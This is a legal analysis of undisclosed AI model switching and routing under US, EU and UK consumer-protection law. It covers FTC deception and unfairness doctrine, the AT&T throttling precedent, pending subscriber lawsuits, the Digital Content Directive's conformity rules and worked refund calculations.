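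An objective difference between models is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice. If nobody can tell a compressed 8-bit copy's answers from the original's, a seller who never mentioned precision has a good defense. But if the seller advertised full precision, that express claim is presumed material, and the seller would have to rebut the presumption.

The FTC is also slower to bring deception cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products need repeat customers. A $20 subscription is fairly cheap and renews every month, but users can't easily tell which model answered them, so a provider that misleads them is less likely to lose their business.

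### The separate test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair under Section 5 without misleading anyone. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury. Orkin, a pest-control company, raised the annual fee on about 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed fee. Each customer lost little, but in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair. Suppose an AI provider used Sonnet to answer a million of the contract requests priced earlier but charged developers Fable's rate. Developers would overpay by only 12 cents per request, but the total would be $120,000.

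Customers can hardly avoid a switch they can't see, so the main dispute would be over the benefits. OpenAI could point out that its later models handled distress much better than GPT-4o, and providers that route to save money could point to free access and higher usage limits. But those benefits come from switching models, so if the FTC challenged only the secrecy, the provider would have to show that hiding the switch had benefits of its own.

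Unfairness can also support a general duty to disclose. The FTC requires sellers of home insulation to test their products by a set method and publish the result, called the R-value. It based the general requirement on unfairness because buyers had no standard measurement for comparing products. Buyers of AI models are in a similar position when two hosts sell the same model at different precisions.

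### Four kinds of switch

The strength of a deception case depends on what the provider showed the user:

| What happened | Easiest element to prove | Most contested element |
|---|---|---|
| A label names a model that did not answer | Materiality, since the claim is express | Whether the label was false, and how often |
| The user picked a model, another answered, and no label said so | A reasonable user's expectation | Materiality |
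| The user chose an "auto" mode described only in general terms | Materiality, if the router affects cost or quality | What a reasonable user expects from "auto" |
| A clear label announced the fallback | Materiality | Whether anything misled the user |

When a label is false, as in the Perplexity complaints, little legal argument remains once the facts are clear. A software fault is no defense, although the FTC might not sue over a mistake the company quickly corrected. Finding out which model answered is difficult. The FTC can demand a company's internal records during an investigation, but a subscriber can get them only by suing and defeating early attempts to have the case dismissed.

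If a user picks a model and another one answers without a label, as happened at first with ChatGPT's safety router, the provider will probably argue that the switch was too minor to affect anyone's choice. This argument is more convincing if the router redirects one message in a thousand than if it redirects one in three. The FTC could respond by citing the subscribers who demanded GPT-4o back after GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI's decision to restore it as a paid feature. OpenAI could also say that it had announced the router in a blog post, but users who didn't read the post could still be misled by the model menu.

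An "auto" mode is the hardest of these practices to judge without evidence. A provider that says "We choose a model for you" promises very little, but one that says "We choose the best model for your question" could mislead people if its router actually picks the cheapest model that will do. The FTC might need some evidence of what users expect, as it did for the Alaskan crafts, which a survey could provide. Researchers could show 400 people the provider's description of the mode and another 400 a neutral description, then ask both groups how the mode chooses a model. The second group would allow for people who expect the best model whatever they read. If 80 people in the first group and 24 in the second expected the best model, the provider's wording would account for 14 percentage points, about the level that satisfied the court in the Firestone case.

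The FTC would have little basis for challenging an answer that is clearly labeled as coming from a fallback model, as in Claude's apps. It could still examine how the company sold the plan, because the label doesn't excuse misleading advertising. A biologist who subscribes because of Fable's advertised scientific ability needs to know before paying that many of her questions will go to Opus. The label also has to be consistent with the rest of the screen. One subscriber complained in a forum post, "There's been no official announcement, no consent." OpenAI could point to its "GPT-5" label, but the subscriber could reply that the menu still showed GPT-4o.

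### AT&T's "unlimited" data plans

The nearest precedent is the FTC's case against AT&T, which quietly gave some customers a weaker service than their plan promised. These customers had unlimited data plans that AT&T had let them keep, according to JD Supra (2019). In 2011 AT&T began slowing their connections after they used a certain amount of data in a billing period, sometimes as little as 2 gigabytes. KTVU's *AT&T to pay $60M in settlement over allegations it misled customers* reports that some speeds fell by nearly 90 percent, according to the complaint. Browsing the web or watching video became difficult or nearly impossible.

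The FTC sued AT&T in October 2014, by which time the company's data slowdowns had affected more than 3.5 million customers. The FTC told consumers that the practice was unfair because AT&T had not supplied the data customers paid for, and deceptive because it had not told them about the reduced speeds.

AT&T argued that the FTC had no authority over it because it was a "common carrier", a type of business that the FTC Act partly exempts. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018, and AT&T settled the following year for $60 million in partial refunds, or about $17 each if spread evenly over 3.5 million people. Kinney's *AT&T settles FTC data throttling complaint for $60 million* quotes a spokesperson as saying AT&T had not used the practice in that way for years.

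The settlement also bars AT&T from advertising the speed or amount of its data without disclosing any material restriction. Under the FTC's guidance for businesses, a restriction disclosed on a web page must appear close to the claim, and a hyperlink or pop-up is not enough. If the same standard applied to AI, a company advertising a plan with GPT-6 Pro would have to disclose beside the model's name that subscribers get a weaker model after they reach a weekly limit.

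The AT&T case is a weaker precedent than the $60 million settlement suggests. The appeals court ruled only on the FTC's authority, so no court decided whether slowing the connections was unlawful, and the settlement binds only AT&T. "Unlimited" was also an unusually plain promise, and few AI plans promise that a named model will answer every message. On the other hand, customers may never find out that a smaller model answered them, whereas they notice when a video stops playing.

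The FTC would also find it harder to get refunds today. Fair (2019), an outline of advertising law, cites the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency ask a federal court to stop an unlawful practice. For decades the FTC also used that section to obtain refunds, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section does not allow this. The FTC's other ways to recover money are slower or cover only certain violations.

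### Bait and switch

Model routing can sound like bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a cheap television, discourages customers from buying it and sells them a more expensive one. The FTC's *Guides Against Bait Advertising* (1967) explain how the agency applies Section 5 to this practice. The offence is advertising something the seller doesn't want to sell.

Most routing does not fit the FTC's description of bait advertising. A provider that serves Fable for 95 percent of sessions is really selling Fable, and it usually switches people to a cheaper model after they have paid. The FTC's guides fit better if a company uses its best model to attract subscribers while planning to give them a different one. The guides warn sellers against creating a false impression of a product's grade, quality or "currency of model". They also warn against advertising a product without enough stock to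 meet the demand sellers should expect, unless the sellers disclose that supplies are limited. A company that advertised a new model to millions of subscribers, knowing that its servers could answer only a tenth of their requests, would be close to what the stock warning describes.

### California's standard, quality or grade

Many AI companies are based in California, and subscribers have filed several recent suits there. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits sellers from representing that goods or services are "of a particular standard, quality, or grade" if they are of another. This language fits a model switch more closely than anything in the federal rules. A subscriber who chose an "expert" mode and got the fast mode could argue that the provider misrepresented the service's grade.

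The same provision also covers "style or model", but only for goods. An AI subscription looks much more like a service, so a subscriber would normally have to show that the two models differ in standard, quality or grade. That could be difficult if the served model scored higher than the requested one. Whether the subscription counts as a service may also be disputed. In *Ferrington v. McAfee* (2010), a federal judge in California held that antivirus software was neither a good nor a service under the Act. But a chatbot that answers each question on the company's servers seems easier to call a service than a program the customer downloads.

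Consumers who suffer damage can sue for compensation, an order to stop the practice and, in some cases, punitive damages. They can't sign these rights away. But the Act protects only individuals who buy for personal, family or household purposes, so it would not help a clinic or a developer whose product relied on the wrong model.

Businesses can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They must have lost money or property, and they can recover only what the defendant took from them. For a developer billed at Fable's rate for Sonnet's answers, that would be the overcharge. To recover the cost of losing a client over a bad answer, the developer would need a claim under the contract.

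### Reserving the right to change the service

If a contract lets the provider change its models, a customer's claim for breach of contract may fail, especially when the provider announces the change and customers pay by the month. For example, subscribers who disliked OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT could cancel before their next payment.

The clause has limits even in contract law. Under California law, a company with discretion over what it supplies has to use that discretion in good faith. A provider that used its best model to sell an annual plan and removed the model a week later would have trouble meeting that standard, even if its terms allowed the removal. A provider also can't always rely on terms it added later. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer was not bound by new terms the company had only posted on its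 website.

A provider can mislead subscribers even when its contract allows it to switch models. For example, it may deceive them if it replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 but leaves "GPT-4o" on the screen. Changing the menu would cost the provider almost nothing and would remove most of the legal risk.

### Lawsuits over AI subscriptions

One pending suit directly concerns routing. In June 2026, two Perplexity subscribers filed a proposed class action on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They allege that the company sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature on the $20 Pro plan and sent users' questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure, according to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026). Konnath's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* (2026) reports that they also allege Perplexity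 made the cuts partway through fixed-term subscriptions. That could make a reserved right to change the service harder to defend, because these customers couldn't stop paying the following month.

A better-known case filed the same month, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), concerns how much Claude subscribers can use the service. Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, DC, bought the $200-a-month Max 20x plan, which Anthropic sells as having twenty times the usage of its Pro plan. He claims that this plan and the $100 Max 5x plan provide far less than their names suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max plans* reports that one five-hour session used 15 percent of his weekly allowance. At that rate, he would reach the weekly limit after about 33 hours.

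Kahn's claims are unproven, and no court had certified a class when The Next Web covered the case. He doesn't allege that Anthropic served the wrong model, so even a victory would not establish that secretly switching models is unlawful. The case could still clarify how precisely an AI company must describe what a subscription includes. His evidence includes July 2025 emails in which Anthropic allegedly told subscribers how much weekly use of each model to expect.

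Another suit over the Max plans raises the question of where disclosures should appear. Two former FTC lawyers filed it in July, withdrew it and then filed an expanded version, according to tbreak. Anthropic had answered the first version by arguing that customers could find the relevant limits through links shown during purchase. One of the lawyers, Monica Vaca, replied that people shouldn't have to follow several links to understand what they are buying. The AT&T settlement supports her view, although it doesn't bind Anthropic.

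A fourth case involves a model that allegedly got worse without being replaced. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual, who says Anthropic charged full price during a period of poor service. Anthropic had acknowledged technical problems in March and April 2026 that weakened the reasoning of its coding tool and made it lose context and repeat tasks. If Pascual wins, customers may not need to prove that the model changed to recover money for worse answers.

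The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case about routing. In January 2026 it sued the company behind Pearl, a service that combines AI answers with human experts, but Michigan Public's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026) says the dispute is about locking customers into recurring subscriptions. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, mainly over the dangers of ChatGPT.

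### The FTC's 2026 proposal and state law

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems toward goals their users didn't ask for. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC's main concern is ideological bias, but its reasoning could also apply to routing.

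The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems will try to achieve what the user wants, within the limits of technology and resources. A company may therefore deceive users if it secretly designs a system to pursue something else. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies could avoid liability by being open about their aims, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

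Anthropic's original hidden safeguard on Fable 5 fits this theory closely, since it weakened answers for a purpose that users didn't share, and Anthropic mentioned it only in the system card. Routing to save money fits less clearly, because a provider could describe a cheaper model as a resource limit that users should expect. That defense is more persuasive when the servers are full than when the provider has spare capacity and wants more profit.

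The most disputed part of the proposal concerns state law. The FTC says that obeying a state law is no excuse for deceiving customers, and that federal law may override a state law that conflicts with Section 5. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which it says could push companies to alter answers to avoid discriminatory results. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, wants the FTC to abandon the statement. It argues that the agency has no power to override state laws and has not shown that obeying them deceives anyone. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had already noted that Section 5 does not expressly override state law, and that courts let state consumer laws stand unless a company can't obey both. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that the override theory fits poorly with the FTC Act, but thinks the agency may have meant only that obeying a state law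 is no defense.

The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, according to the Federal Register, and a final version would explain how the FTC reads the law without changing it. Even on the FTC's reading, a state could probably require providers to disclose model switches to users, since a provider can obey both that rule and Section 5 by telling the truth. A state law that required a switch, for example to protect users in crisis, would also be compatible with Section 5 if the provider disclosed the switch. It would conflict only if it required the provider to keep the switch secret.

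## What European Union and United Kingdom law requires

Subscribers in Europe who get the wrong model can object that the provider misled them, much as in the United States. They can also object that the service doesn't match the contract, even if the provider announced the switch. The United Kingdom has similar rules, partly because it was an EU member when it wrote many of them.

### Misleading actions and omissions

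The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. It applies to any company that targets EU consumers, including companies established outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive.

A company commits a misleading action if it gives false information or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about something like a product's main characteristics or price. It commits a misleading omission if it leaves out, hides or delays information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Either way, the practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful.

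A label that names the wrong model is a misleading action if it is likely to affect such a decision. A menu that still shows GPT-4o after GPT-5 has answered could also be a misleading action, since the overall presentation counts. If the screen names no model, whether the omission is misleading depends on whether the user needed the name. The directive makes allowances for limited space, but a model's name fits on any screen. Giving the name only to users who ask, as ChatGPT did at first, could count as hiding it.

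Transactional decisions include whether to keep a product and whether to use a contractual right, such as canceling, so the switch can affect a subscriber's decision even after they have paid. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's proposal would clarify that continuing to use a service also counts. That would help free users, who have no payment to reconsider.

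In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong information from a company could be misleading even if the company gave it by accident to a single person. UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so he canceled on the wrong day and faced an extra charge. Under that ruling, Perplexity could not excuse a wrong model icon by calling it a bug.

Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices their own remedies, including compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract.

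### Does the service match the contract?

*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, sets minimum standards for digital products. It defines a digital service as one that lets a consumer "create, process, store or access data in digital form", which fits a chatbot well. An EU subscriber therefore doesn't have to argue over whether software is a good or a service, as a Californian subscriber may have to.

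The directive also covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. It probably covers free users whose conversations help train later models.

The service must conform to the contract in two ways. First, it must have the description, quality and features that the contract requires. If the contract lets the subscriber select a model by name, serving another model under that name breaches this requirement, even if the substitute scores higher on tests. The provider may reply that the contract promises only "ChatGPT" and that the model menu is a convenience, but that argument is weak if the plan's sales page lists the models.

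Second, the service must have the qualities normal for its type and that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. It must also match any trial version. A company that let people try its large model for a week and then gave paying subscribers the small one would have trouble meeting the trial requirement.

A company can depart from this second standard only if it specifically told the consumer about the departure before the sale and the consumer "expressly and separately accepted" it. Ticking a box could be enough, but accepting the general terms of service would not. A provider selling a plan with unusually frequent fallbacks could therefore ask new subscribers to accept the fallbacks separately.

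These standards apply for the whole subscription, and the subscriber can't waive them in advance. If the service falls short, the company must normally have a chance to fix it free of charge. If it can't or doesn't, the subscriber can get part of the price back. The subscriber can also end the contract unless the company proves the problem is minor.

The directive also eases the subscriber's burden of proof. The subscriber must show some sign that the service didn't conform, such as the mismatched fields that Perplexity's subscribers found. Because the provider knows more about its own systems, it must then prove that the service did conform during the subscription. A provider that kept no record of which model answered would have little evidence to present.

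### When a provider may change the service

Article 19 of the directive lets a company change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, on these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The company tells the consumer about it clearly.
4. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the company also gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its date and the right to leave or keep the old version.

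A clause that lets the provider change its models "at any time for any reason" fails the first condition because it gives no real reason. Examples of valid reasons in the directive's introductory notes include a new technical environment, more users and "other important operational reasons". A capacity shortage fits easily, and protecting users in distress probably does too. Saving money is more doubtful, because almost any change could count as operational if lower costs were enough. But the examples are not a complete list, and a provider could argue that it needs cheaper models to serve a growing number of users.

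If the change does more than minor harm, the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. For example, suppose someone pays €240 for a year, and the provider removes the model they use most after four months. If the loss is more than minor and they leave at once, they get back €160 for the remaining eight months. They cannot end the contract on this ground if the provider lets them keep the old model at no extra cost and the service still conforms to the contract.

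The test for harm is objective. A court would look at the purpose of the service and at the quality and features normal for its type, so a subscriber who only missed GPT-4o's tone might not count as harmed. Tone could matter, however, in an app sold for companionship. American deception law is more generous about customers' preferences, since the FTC takes them as given.

Even a subscriber who qualifies gets only the right to end the contract, because Article 19 doesn't require a provider to keep running a model it has validly withdrawn.

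### Is one rerouted message a modification?

The directive doesn't define "modification", although its notes mention updates and upgrades. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law journal article, treats the word's meaning as one of its main questions. An update usually changes a service for everyone from a certain date, whereas a router may switch models for one message and switch back for the next.

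On one reading, the rerouted message is a failure to conform, because the subscriber's plan and menu still offer GPT-4o but the provider did not supply it for that message. The directive's notes support this reading by treating short interruptions as failures to conform if they recur or are "more than negligible". A single switch during an outage might be negligible, but daily switches would not be. The provider could not rely on a clause reserving the right to modify the service, because it has not modified anything.

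On the other reading, the provider modified the service when it turned the router on, and each later switch is part of how the modified service works. ChatGPT's safety router fits this reading because, from September 2025, every conversation could be subject to a new rule. The provider would have to meet Article 19's conditions once, by announcing the router clearly and, if the router did more than minor harm, by offering subscribers a way out. It would not have to notify them under Article 19 each time a message was switched.

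The second reading makes more sense for a lasting policy, because it would be odd to require an email before a router reacts to a message the user has just typed. But the second reading protects a provider only while the provider follows its announced policy. If the announcement covers only acute distress and the router also switches harmless personal messages, the first reading applies to those switches because they fall outside the announced modification.

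The choice between the readings often won't affect the result. If a provider modifies the service without meeting the conditions, and the service no longer conforms, consumers keep their ordinary remedies. The second reading helps a provider only if it wrote a proper clause and told its subscribers it was turning on a router. If the router was already running when someone subscribed, nothing has been modified for that person, so the only question is what the contract and the sales page led them to expect.

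### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. It does not require anyone to name the model, so a notice such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would satisfy it both before and after a switch between models.

The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. Providers must give instructions to the organizations that use these systems. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and changes planned in advance. The systems must also log events automatically. An unplanned change that affects a system's compliance can require a new assessment.

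Suppose a company tests a hiring tool with one model, and a router later sends half of the applications to a smaller one. The accuracy figure in the instructions would no longer describe the tool, and the company would probably have to assess the tool again. The employer would be entitled to accurate instructions. The employer would have to tell job applicants that it was using a high-risk AI system, but not which model had read their applications.

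These high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer after a vote recorded in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for standalone high-risk systems. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly provided more time.

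Developers already have some protection. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build on them. The documentation must describe the model's capabilities and limitations, and details such as its release date and how to integrate it. The rules on these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

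If OpenAI points "chat-latest" to a new model, developers should be able to get documentation for that model under the EU AI Act. But the Act doesn't require each response to identify the model that wrote it, so a developer could have excellent documentation for two models and still not know which one answered.

Developers otherwise depend mostly on their contracts, because the two consumer directives don't protect businesses. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises to email business customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, with 30 days' notice. Article 19 gives consumers much longer, and testing a replacement model could easily take more than five business days.

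### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, could change how the EU enforces these rules. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping its rules on misleading actions and omissions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions when the proposal appeared, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If adopted, the regulation would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

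The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A menu that shows one model while another answers might break this rule, though it might already break the existing one. The larger change would be in enforcement, because the Commission could investigate some cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

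The proposal also covers conflicts of interest, but only for AI agents that can make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, consumers could let an agent buy things without asking them each time. But if the agent's provider took a payment for proposing a purchase, or had another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and wait for the consumer's approval.

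A router that picks its owner's model over a competitor's creates a similar conflict of interest, but the rule would not cover it because choosing a model to answer a message doesn't conclude a contract. If lawmakers extended the rule to routers, they would do better to copy only its disclosure requirement, since a router would be useless if users had to approve the model for every message.

### The United Kingdom

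The UK's current rules on unfair practices, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect on April 6, 2025, and replaced regulations based on the EU's 2005 directive. They still prohibit misleading actions and omissions that are likely to affect the average consumer's decisions, so switching models without telling the user would raise much the same questions as in the EU.

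UK law is stricter about offers that show a price. An offer that shows a product and its price must state the product's main characteristics, and the regulator doesn't have to show that leaving one out would have affected anyone's decision. If a $200 plan is sold mainly on access to GPT-6 Pro, a weekly limit that moves subscribers to a weaker model is arguably a main characteristic.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, can decide that a company has broken these rules without first going to court, and can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The FTC has no comparable power to fine a company for a first deceptive practice.

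The UK never adopted the Digital Content Directive, because the deadline fell after Brexit had taken full effect. It relies instead on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If the contract lets a company modify the content, the modified version must meet the same standards. The company may improve it or add features as long as it still matches the description. Replacing GPT-4o with a better model could therefore be a breach if the company still described it as GPT-4o.

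The Act has no equivalent of Article 19's 30-day right to end the contract. But its list of potentially unfair terms includes those that let a company change a product's characteristics without a valid reason, so a court could refuse to enforce a broad change clause. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to consumers in both the UK and the European Economic Area, so their clauses have to comply with both UK and EU law.

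A court might decide that a chatbot subscription is a service rather than digital content. The subscriber would still have a good argument. Anything a company tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer relies on it, including in decisions made after signing up, and choosing a named model from a menu looks like such a decision. The usual first remedy for a faulty service is to perform it again, which here could mean running the question on the model the subscriber chose.

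In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. One is that consumers and businesses should be given information about the models' risks and limitations. The principles are not binding and don't call for a label naming the model behind each answer.

### The same switch under three systems

Suppose a subscriber pays 20 dollars, euros or pounds a month and always selects the provider's large model. In one month, the provider sends 90 of the subscriber's 300 messages to its small model and does not label the answers. The terms of service let the provider "change its models at any time".

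| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection | The menu misled the subscriber | The service didn't match the contract, and the menu was misleading | The same two objections |
| Effect of the change clause | May defeat a contract claim, but doesn't excuse deception | Little, since it gives no valid reason | Little if a court finds it unfair, and the service must still match its description |
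| Who can act | FTC, state authorities, or the subscriber under state law | National authorities, consumer organizations or the subscriber | CMA, other enforcers or the subscriber |
| What the subscriber might get | Depends on the state | A fix, then a partial refund or an end to the contract | A fix or repeat performance, then a partial refund |

The EU's Digital Content Directive bases the refund on the loss of value. Suppose a subscriber pays €20 and a small model answers 30 percent of the messages instead of the large one. If the small model's answers are worth half as much, the subscriber lost 15 percent of the fee's value, or €3. If a court used token prices instead, and the small model cost a quarter as much, the loss would be 22.5 percent, or €4.50. Neither method is obviously right, because the price of a flat subscription doesn't show what each model is worth.

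A subscriber is unlikely to sue over €3, but the same loss across a million subscribers would total €3 million. EU law lets approved consumer organizations bring cases for many people at once. American subscribers can try a class action, as Perplexity subscribers have. The UK allows large opt-out class actions for breaches of competition law but generally not for consumer claims like this one, so a British subscriber would depend more on the CMA.

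If the provider clearly labels all 90 answers, most of the deception case in the United States disappears, apart from any complaint about how the provider advertised the plan. In the EU and the UK, the subscriber can still object that the contract included the large model and the provider supplied the small one, because a label doesn't change what the subscriber bought. To avoid that claim, the provider would have to describe the plan differently before the sale, for example as access to the large model for a stated number of messages, then the small one.
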